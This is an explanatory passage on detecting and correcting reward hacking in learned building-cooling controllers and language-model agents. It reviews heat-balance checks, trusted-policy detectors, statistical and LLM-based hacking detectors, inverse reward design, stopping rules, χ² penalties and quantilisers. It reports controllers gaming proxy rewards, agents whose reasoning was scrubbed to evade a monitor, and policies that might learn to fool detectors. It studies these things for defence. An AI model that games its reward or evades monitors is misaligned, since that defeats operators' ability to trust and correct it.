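Heat has to go somewhere, which allows operators to check one instrument against others. Warming a kilogram of water by one degree takes about 4.19 kJ, so the heat that a stream of water carries away, in kilowatts, is

4.19 × flow in kg/s × temperature rise in K.

Water flowing at 20 kg/s and warming by 6 K carries away about 503 kW of heat, which matches servers drawing 500 kW. If the instruments show a rise of only 3 K, the water accounts for half of the heat. Either a sensor or the server load figure is wrong, or heat is leaving another way.

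Operators can narrow down the cause by checking the loop to the cooling towers. Suppose the chiller's compressor draws 100 kW while it removes the 503 kW. Nearly all of that power also becomes heat in the tower loop, which should then carry about 603 kW and, at 24 kg/s, warm by 6 K. If it does, the chilled-water instruments are probably at fault. If the tower loop also warms by only 3 K and the compressor draws 50 kW, the chiller is removing about 250 kW. The operators should then check whether heat is leaving by another route or the load figure is wrong.

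A heat balance might have helped resolve the 2°F (1.1 K) disagreement between two thermometers in the chiller plants of Luo and colleagues. In the example above, a supply sensor that read 1.1 K too low would make the rise look like 7.1 K and the heat like 595 kW, almost a fifth more than the 503 kW an accurate sensor would give. Nobody meters the heat that people and sunshine bring into a university building, so the engineers would have had to compare against the tower loop, which would have required an accurate flow meter and return-water thermometer.

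Some plants already collect the data this check requires. *Data Driven Chiller Plant Energy Optimization with Domain Knowledge* (2018) describes one that records power, cooling load and heat balance every minute. Short mismatches are normal because walls and equipment absorb heat as a room warms and release it later, so the comparison works best over hours.

The heat balance doesn't show whether the room is at the right temperature. Once conditions are steady, the cooling system removes the same 500 kW of heat from a room at 12°C as from one at 35°C. A controller that cools only the thermometer also passes this check, so operators still need to compare that thermometer's readings with those from the servers' own thermometers.

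Other checks use past data to learn which readings normally move together. *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning* (2021) lists several. One looks for broken correlations, and another, for large chillers, uses principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns across many readings. These checks don't need an equation for the plant. But a new controller may change the patterns by running the plant differently, and a check trained under the old control rules could then raise an alarm even though every sensor is working.

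Physical relationships remain more reliable when the controller changes. *Fault Diagnosis Method Based on Scaling Law for On-line Refrigerant Leak Detection* (2019) estimates how much refrigerant an air conditioner has lost from the refrigerant's temperature, using a power law that links two measured quantities. The paper argues that examples of real faults are too scarce to train on, whereas the law comes from the physics of leakage and applies to systems of different designs.

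### Comparison with a trusted policy

Operators who can't measure the true objective may still have a controller whose behaviour they accept. Pan and colleagues based a test called Polynomaly on this situation. They trained policies of many sizes in their traffic and epidemic simulators and estimated each one's true reward from 5 to 32 runs. One of the researchers then compared these rewards and labelled each policy acceptable, problematic or ambiguous, and the team dropped the ambiguous ones. For the trusted policy, which represents the controller operators already accept, they chose a small or medium-sized network with acceptable but not outstanding results.

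Their detectors had no access to the true reward. At each step, they measured how far a policy's action probabilities differed from the trusted policy's, using either the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance, two standard ways to compare probability distributions. For example, if a trusted controller picks a 45°F setpoint 90% of the time and 47°F otherwise, and a new one reverses those shares, the Hellinger distance between them is 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. The detectors then summarised each run by the mean or range of these distances.

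Each score below is an AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A detector that guesses at random would score about 50%.

| Simulator and fault in the proxy | Jensen–Shannon, mean | Hellinger, mean | Hellinger, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic merge, wrong weight | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Traffic merge, area too small | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
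| Traffic merge, speed for travel time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weight | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost left out | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. In the task in the third row, large networks parked their cars on the slip road. This was about as obvious a failure as the simulators produced, yet both averages did little better than guessing. The range did well on the epidemic and poorly on the small-area fault, so an operator would have to know the kind of failure in advance to pick the right detector.

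These detectors measure how unusual a policy is, so they can flag improvements as well as drift. In Luo and colleagues' plants, the rule-based controller kept the water going to the chillers' condensers at a fixed temperature setpoint, while the learned controller varied the setpoint and chose lower values on average. Any comparison of the controllers' actions would have flagged this difference from the start. The same comparison could easily have missed a real fault, such as a thermometer reading two degrees low while the new controller behaved just like the old one.

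Pan and colleagues also warn about using such a detector in training to discourage odd behaviour. The policy would then be optimising against the detector and might learn to behave oddly in ways the detector doesn't flag.

### Statistical detectors of reward hacking

The most ambitious attempt to detect reward hacking in conventional reinforcement learning is a July 2025 study by Shihab and colleagues, revised in January 2026 as *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. The original version uses six detectors for different signs of reward hacking and combines their results by weighted vote.

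| Detector | What it looks for | Usable in a plant? |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | An abnormal ratio of proxy to true reward | Only with a true reward |
| Proxy optimisation | A fall in the correlation between the two | Only with a true reward |
| Reward tampering | Odd reward statistics, such as sudden jumps | Yes |
| Objective misalignment | Unusual sequences of actions | Yes |
| Exploitation patterns | Scores far outside the normal range | Yes |
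| Wireheading | Interference with the reward software | Yes, but blind to cold air aimed at a sensor |

Three experts labelled 2,156 training episodes, agreed closely, and judged that 21.3% involved hacking. The other 13,091 episodes had no human labels, so the researchers counted an episode as hacking when at least three detectors agreed. They acknowledge that this is circular and calculate accuracy only from the experts' labels.

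On those episodes, 78.4% of the detectors' alarms were correct (precision), and the detectors caught 81.7% of the hacking episodes (recall). If the same rates applied to all 2,156 episodes, the detectors would catch about 375 of the 459 hacking episodes and raise 103 false alarms on the 1,697 clean ones, a false-alarm rate of 6%.

That rate would be a nuisance in a plant where drift is rare. Suppose the detectors judge each day's operation and the controller drifts on one day in a hundred. Over 1,000 days, the detectors would catch eight of the ten bad days and raise about 60 false alarms, so seven alarms in eight would be false. Shihab and colleagues note that a stricter threshold can raise precision to between 85 and 90%, but recall then falls to between 65 and 70%. In this plant, false alarms would still outnumber real ones by at least three to one, and staff who had investigated dozens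 of false alarms might well stop checking.

The more serious obstacle is that two of the detectors need the true reward, and these two deal with the categories that made up 71% of the hacking. A simulator can supply the true reward at every step, but if a cooling plant could do that, its designers would train on it. Shihab and colleagues found that removing any one detector did only modest damage, but they don't report removing both of these together. A better guide for a plant may be one of their comparison methods, a neural network that learns what normal sequences of states, actions and rewards look like and flags the rest. It had a precision of 72.4% and a recall of 67.1%.

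Shihab and colleagues tested their detectors in environments that bear little resemblance to a cooling plant. They used five Atari games, four simulated walking or running tasks, three grid mazes and three environments built to provoke hacking, followed by simulated versions of a recommendation system, a competitive game and a robot. Unlike a game, which restarts after every episode, a plant runs continuously through changing seasons. Detecting hacking took 12.3 episodes on average, which would be nearly two weeks if an episode lasted a day. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that simulation may have made their results look better.

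The original version also contains inconsistencies that call for caution. It reports the combined detector's area under the curve as 0.808 in a table and 0.863 in a figure caption. One passage describes all 2,156 labelled episodes as free of hacking, although the experts found hacking in a fifth of them.

Engineers who study ordinary chiller faults have much better test data. *Detecting and Diagnosing Incipient Building Faults Using Uncertainty Information* (2019) uses records from a real 90-ton chiller in which researchers deliberately plugged condenser tubes, reduced the water flow, let refrigerant out and added nitrogen, testing each fault under 27 operating conditions. There seems to be no similar record of a controller gaming its reward on a real chiller, so nobody can say how often any of these detectors would be right there.

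### Detectors that read what a model did

Most detection work in 2026 concerns language models, and it has started to address cases where the true reward is unavailable. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers secretly added bonuses for habits such as self-praise or a particular tone, then tested whether detectors could identify from the training record when hacking began. The detectors had no access to the bonuses or the unbiased score. The reference answers are also imprecise, with an onset interval 4 training steps wide in one run and 142 in another.

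*Terminal Wrench* (2026) measured how much a detector depends on written reasoning. GPT-5.4 rated how suspicious each record of a coding agent's work looked, with the alarm threshold set to flag 5% of records of honest work. It caught 82% of the hacks when it could read the agent's full reasoning, 62% after the researchers rewrote the reasoning to remove any mention of hacking, and 44% when it saw only the commands and their results. A conventional cooling controller likewise records only settings and readings, without the reasons for them.

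*RH-Detect* (2026), which pools eleven public data sets, found a similar weakness. Off-the-shelf language models scored AUROCs of 0.817 to 0.962 on its main set of tasks, but the four best were less accurate on the two sources where agents used tools over many turns, which is closer to how a language model would run a plant.

### Improvement or exploit?

Someone still has to decide what an alarm means. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so people can review only a sample. In the chiller plants, unit tests of the model and comparisons with the old rules helped engineers choose what to check.

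Experts can be wrong both when they distrust a system's behaviour and when they approve of it. The Iowa operators were suspicious of settings that turned out to save energy, while the people judging the simulated robot hand approved of a grasp that never happened. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites the robot case as evidence that behaviour is often hard to evaluate reliably even in very simple environments.

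In Luo and colleagues' plants, colder condenser water went with lower total plant power. But the controller's reward also measured plant energy, which an exploit would lower too, so checking the reward again can't show whether the saving was real. The trade-off between towers and chillers gives a physical reason to think it was, and the operators can check that separately. If the saving is real, the heat balance should show the plant still delivering as much cooling as before. The case for the 47°F chiller setpoint is weaker because it depends on which sensor was right.

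Operators can also try the strange setting, as the Iowa staff did, ideally alternating it daily with the old one. A few weeks of this can show whether energy use falls, but not whether slightly damper air will corrode the servers' contacts over the following year.

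## How drift is corrected

Operators who conclude that a controller has drifted can rewrite its reward, limit how strongly it optimises that reward, or remove some decisions from its control. Most people would rewrite the reward first, which makes sense if they know what is wrong with it.

### Rewriting the reward

A reward band removes the incentive for the endless cooling that froze the machine room. Suppose the controller loses a point for each degree above 27°C or below 18°C, loses no points for temperatures in between, and always loses wP for power. Building engineers already use a similar "zero energy band", which Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe as a range in which the temperature floats and the plant neither heats nor cools.

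The band makes w much easier to choose. Under −T − wP, only weights between about 0.50 and 0.72 kept the room in the safe range. With the band, any positive weight below about 0.72 keeps it there. Nothing rewards cooling inside the band, so the room warms to 27°C. The next degree of warming would save about 1.4 kW but add a one-point penalty, so the controller gains from it only if 1.4w is more than 1. A designer who picks w = 0.1 could raise it about sevenfold before the room left the safe range. The penalty outside the band must still be steep enough, and the linear reward's penalty in the simulated data centre was not.

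A temperature band can also create a new gap between the reward and the designers' intent. If the operators later replace power use in the reward with an hourly electricity bill, the controller may gain by cooling the room to 18°C on cheap night power and letting it warm to 27°C by day. The reward doesn't penalise this swing, although swings seemed to harm disks and servers more than a high average temperature did.

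Turning the temperature penalty into a constraint removes the need for a weight on temperature. *Correlated Proxies* objects that this only shifts the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing the constraints. The commercial chiller plants support this objection, since they needed 83 limits and the engineers had to revise some of them.

Something also has to enforce the limit. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe an energy-storage system in which a simple controller adjusts any action from the learned controller that would break a limit. This guarantees compliance but gives the learned controller too little feedback in training. If the air supply must stay at or above 64°F, for example, requests for 50°F, 60°F and 64°F all result in 64°F and earn the same reward, so the learned controller can't learn that the first two were out of bounds. The designers of the storage system added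 penalties to the reward for this reason. These penalties again require a weight, but a badly chosen one now does less damage because the simple controller still enforces the limit.

The third repair is to add a penalty for what the reward omits, as the heat-pump researchers did for compressor starts. Their penalty was too small to matter, and the controller could avoid it by keeping its output near zero. Extra terms may also create new loopholes. In 600 training runs, Shihab and colleagues found 9.4% more reward hacking with complex rewards than with simple ones, and 31.2% less with rewards closely aligned with the true objective. A new term is therefore worth adding if it corrects a real omission, but adding terms as a precaution may increase hacking.

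They also compared several repairs.

| Repair | Reduction in hacking | Loss of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing the reward | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| Constraints on behaviour | 28.1% | 5.7% |
| Several objectives in the reward | 41.3% | 6.8% |
| Adversarial training | 47.8% | 8.4% |
| Combined approach | 54.6% | 9.1% |

The combined approach would cut hacking from 21.3% to about 10% if applied to the episodes that the study's experts labelled. Shihab and colleagues found that constraints did worse than rebalancing on both measures, but they say little about how they implemented either, so this is only weak evidence against the limits in a chiller plant. They also expect worse trade-offs in real deployments.

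### Treating the reward as evidence

These repairs all depend on someone noticing what the reward left out. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a method for omissions that nobody has noticed. The controller treats the written reward as evidence of what its designers wanted in the conditions they had in mind, and stays uncertain about what they would want in others.

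The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in training. Formally, the probability that they write a particular proxy is proportional to

exp(β × V),

where V is the true value of the behaviour that the proxy produces in the training environment, and β reflects how good the designers are at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then works backwards from the written proxy to the true rewards that could plausibly lie behind it.

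Suppose the designers wrote a reward for a room that only recirculated its own dry air. Humidity never changed, so they left it out of the reward. Staff later install dampers that let in outside air, and on a damp night opening them would save 10 kW, worth one point of reward. A controller that maximises the reward as written opens them. But any weight on humidity would have led to the same behaviour in training, so leaving it out is not evidence that humidity is harmless. The controller might instead assign equal probability to three possibilities, with these invented scores.

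| What the designers may have wanted | Dampers shut | Dampers open |
|---|---|---|
| Humidity doesn't matter | 0 | 1 |
| Damp air is harmful | 0 | −1 |
| Damp air is useful | 0 | 3 |

The average score for opening the dampers is 1, so a controller that maximises the average opens them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that averaging discards the uncertainty that the method estimated. Their planner instead compares the worst score for each action, which is −1 for opening the dampers and 0 for keeping them shut, so they stay shut.

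That choice depends on what counts as zero. If the table measured scores relative to open dampers, shutting them would score −1, 1 and −3, and opening them would always score 0. The worst-case rule would then open them. In a preliminary comparison, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by setting zero at typical training conditions, which here means shut dampers.

"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method on grid maps. A simulated robot was given a reward designed for reaching a target over dirt and grass, then placed on a map that was 5% lava. A robot that followed the reward literally would drive through the lava, while one using inverse reward design reliably avoided it in the simple versions of the task. In a harder version, the robot had 50 raw measurements of each square and no lava detector. The method still helped, but both robots did worse when the designer had defined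 the reward using the output of a terrain classifier. The classifier could mistake lava for the target, which misled the literal robot. The robot using inverse reward design had to infer the true reward from behaviour planned on terrain that was already classified, which was harder than inferring it from raw measurements.

Another test used two sensors that agreed in training and disagreed on the new map. The robot went to a target that both sensors recognised. With the same caution, the chiller plant with the mismatched thermometers would have kept the water at or below 45°F by both readings, giving up the saving from the 47°F setpoint until someone found out which thermometer was wrong.

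This kind of caution also rules out unexpected benefits. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava, and suggest using its uncertainty to decide when to ask the designers a question. The method requires repeated planning, which is slow in a complicated environment. The experiments covered only rewards that were weighted sums of features.

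The possible true rewards that the controller considers also have to include the right ones. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that they need not match the proxies the designer chose from, so they can account for humidity even if none of those proxies did. But if nobody includes humidity, or the room has no humidity sensor, the controller can't guard against damp air.

### Stopping before the proxy fails

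A different approach leaves the reward alone and optimises it less. Karwowski and colleagues, who found that the true reward sometimes rises and then falls as a program optimises a proxy, derived a rule for stopping before the fall. The designers first set an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. At 0° the two rank all policies identically. Training then stops when

gain in proxy ÷ change in behaviour < G × sin θ.

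The change in behaviour is the distance between the old and new frequencies with which the policy takes each action in each situation, and G is the largest gain that one unit of change could bring. The gain per unit of change is usually large early in training and shrinks as the policy approaches the limits of what is possible. Training stops when this gain falls below half of G if θ is 30°, or below about a sixth of G if θ is 10°. Continuing past that point would worsen at least one true reward within the angle θ.

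The rule prevented a fall in every experiment, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. Only about a fifth of the experiments would have shown a fall without it, so in most runs it gave up reward unnecessarily. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall is essential. If the designers set θ too low, the result can be as bad as with no rule. To set θ well, they need an independent way to judge the true reward, such as expert ratings.

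A plant engineer can't expect the same protection from halting training halfway. In these experiments, lower optimisation pressure meant that the policy chose its actions more randomly, and the researchers computed each policy almost exactly. A half-trained neural network may control temperatures poorly because it hasn't finished learning.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

*Correlated Proxies* lets training run to the end but charges the new policy for leaving familiar territory. The controller maximises

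J − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²).

J is the new policy's average proxy reward. Under the trusted policy, σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward and r is its correlation with the true reward. χ² is calculated by dividing how often the new policy takes each action in each situation by how often the trusted policy does, averaging this ratio over everything the new policy does, and subtracting 1. The penalty is larger when the correlation is weaker.

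Suppose the old rules keep a room at 30°C for 30% of the time, 24°C for 69% and 15°C for 1%. The proxy is −T, and the true reward is 1 at 24°C and 0 at the other two temperatures. The correlation r between the two is then about 0.87, and λ is about 1.5.

| Policy | Gain in proxy | Penalty | Net | Time at 24°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 0 | 0 | 0 | 69% |
| Always 24°C | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 100% |
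| 93% at 24°C, 7% at 15°C | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 93% |
| Always 15°C | 10.7 | 14.7 | −4.0 | 0% |

Without the penalty, the policy that freezes the room easily scores highest. With it, the highest-scoring policy keeps the room at 24°C about 93% of the time. This is slightly worse than always holding 24°C, because the proxy still rewards some cold, but much better than the old rules. *Correlated Proxies* proves that any policy with a net figure above zero earns a higher true reward than the trusted policy, but it doesn't prove that such a policy exists.

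Developers of language models already use a related penalty, which compares only the probabilities of actions and uses a gentler measure called the KL divergence. But in a system that runs for many steps, small changes in action can add up. In the simulated diabetes task, a policy that usually gave only slightly less insulin than the trusted one left the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A chilled-water valve that is always slightly too far closed could similarly let a room warm up. A penalty that also compares the situations each policy reaches catches this, and in most of the simulators that made a large difference. The values below are medians of five runs, and higher is better.

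| Simulator | Trusted policy | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

All the penalised policies did far better than policies trained on the proxy alone. In the traffic and glucose tasks, the χ² penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. In the epidemic task it achieved only about 11%, presumably because good policies there differ greatly from the trusted policy.

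These results make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers tried several values of λ and reported the one that scored best on the true reward, which plant operators can't measure. Calculating λ from the formula doesn't avoid the problem, because r also depends on the true reward. However, the χ² penalty worked over a wider range of values than penalties on actions alone.

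The guarantee also covers only actions and situations that the trusted policy has some chance of reaching. That would make it hard to find an unfamiliar improvement, such as running condenser water colder than the old rules allowed. If operators calculate r from a faulty thermometer, they will set the penalty too low.

### Sampling from the better actions

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser, which ranks the actions a trusted policy might take by their expected score. It then picks at random from the top fraction q, in the same proportions as the trusted policy would, instead of seeking the best action. According to *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor was a researcher, a quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted policy.

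Suppose the trusted policy chooses evenly among 1,000 settings and exactly one does a unit of harm, so the expected harm is 0.001. With q at 0.1, the quantiliser chooses among the 100 settings with the highest scores. If the harmful one is among them, the quantiliser picks it one time in a hundred, so the expected harm is 0.001/0.1 = 0.01. If the harmful setting has the highest score, a maximiser picks it every time and the expected harm is 1.

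A quantiliser may score only slightly below the maximum. If the 1,000 scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, it averages about 95, compared with 50 for the trusted policy. Reducing q to 0.01 raises the quantiliser's average to about 99.5 but also raises the limit on expected harm to 0.1.

The guarantee is weaker for a controller that acts repeatedly. At 288 decisions a day, an expected harm of 0.01 per decision adds up to 2.88 a day, compared with 0.288 under the trusted policy. The tenfold limit can also fail when harm comes from a combination of settings. If water condenses only after two very cold settings in a row, and the trusted policy chooses each setting independently, the quantiliser can make each cold setting ten times as likely and the pair a hundred times as likely. Choosing among plans for a whole day would restore the limit, but there are far more plans to search. MIRI acknowledges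 that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games and that much depends on which trusted policy the designers choose.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilisation on three simulated tasks. In one, a car had to climb a hill to a finish line, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning. The third was a pinball game in which a player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey ranked recordings of people playing each task by their proxy reward and trained quantilisers to imitate the highest-ranked ones.

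The quantilisers did better than ordinary optimisers on all three tasks, because every optimiser gamed its proxy. They did somewhat worse than plain imitation of all the recordings on the car and pinball tasks. A quantiliser with q at 0.01 did substantially better than imitation, but only on the hopping task. The abstract's claim that quantilisation "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore too generous. Given these results, an operator could reasonably ask why not just keep the trusted controller.

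Carey also clarifies that the guarantee applies only if outcomes can be at most slightly better than their proxy scores suggest, though they can be much worse. If the proxy can underrate good actions without limit, the quantiliser may discard them, and the guarantee no longer applies. Of the three tasks, only pinball met this condition, yet the quantilisers did best at hopping. The theory didn't predict the results well because the quantilisers had learned from a limited set of recordings and copied them imperfectly.

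### More capable agents

A patch to the reward blocks a particular exploit, so a more capable agent may find another one. A quantiliser's limit holds however capable the agent is, because ability affects only the ranking of the actions, and no action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. The stopping rule and the χ² penalty also have guarantees that hold for any optimiser, provided the value of θ or r is correct. These guarantees are theoretical, and the practical versions of the methods are less secure. *Correlated Proxies* estimates χ² with a second neural network trained to tell the two policies apart, and a capable policy might learn to fool it.

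Experiments offer only indirect evidence about whether repairs hold up against increasingly capable agents. Shihab and colleagues compared repairs on standard tasks in 2025 but did not test this. They did list agents that learn to evade detectors as one reason to expect worse results in practice. In the language-model studies described earlier, neither naming the exploit in the instructions nor further training worked for every kind of task.

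*Correlated Proxies* tested a language model using a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. Training on the proxy alone cut the true score from 16.37 to 9.16, while adding a KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and a χ² penalty raised it to 16.94. The researchers didn't train a model on the "true" reward for comparison because, worryingly, they found that enough optimisation could hack that too. Penalising actions and penalising situations are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response, but the researchers expect the difference to matter more as developers train agents over long conversations and with tools.

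### Leaving the controller fewer decisions

Operators can also limit the damage from a bad reward without fixing it. If they restrict the model machine room to setpoints between 20 and 27°C, a controller rewarded with −T stops at 20°C and uses about 47 kW for cooling, compared with 64 kW at 12°C. It still wastes energy, but the room stays in the safe range as long as the thermometer is accurate. The restriction also prevents the controller from discovering anything useful outside the range, a limitation Google accepted when it kept its own controller within narrow bounds.

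Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a cautious setup: the learned controller only chooses setpoints within a comfort band, and it changes them far less often than the local circuits adjust the equipment. The plant keeps its existing controls, so operators can return to the old setpoints without replacing anything. They can also hand over control in stages, first letting the system monitor the plant, then having it suggest changes, and only later letting it act. Building owners who can't or won't allow automatic control can carry out the suggestions by hand. Working by hand limits how often the system can act, and it protects the plant only if the people approving the suggestions can recognise a bad one.

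When drift appears, returning to fixed rules gives the operators time to find the cause. If the switch is automatic, it needs a trigger that doesn't rely on the controller's own thermometer. The fixed rules also need updating, because rules written for last year's servers may not suit this year's.

The operators then retrain the controller. They may be able to reuse much of their data, since they can calculate what the revised reward would have been for each past action, provided they recorded every quantity in the new formula. If the missing term was humidity and nobody logged it, the controller has to learn its effect from new operation or a simulator. The operators then need to compare the retrained controller with the fixed rules, ideally by running them on alternate days, as in the chiller trials.
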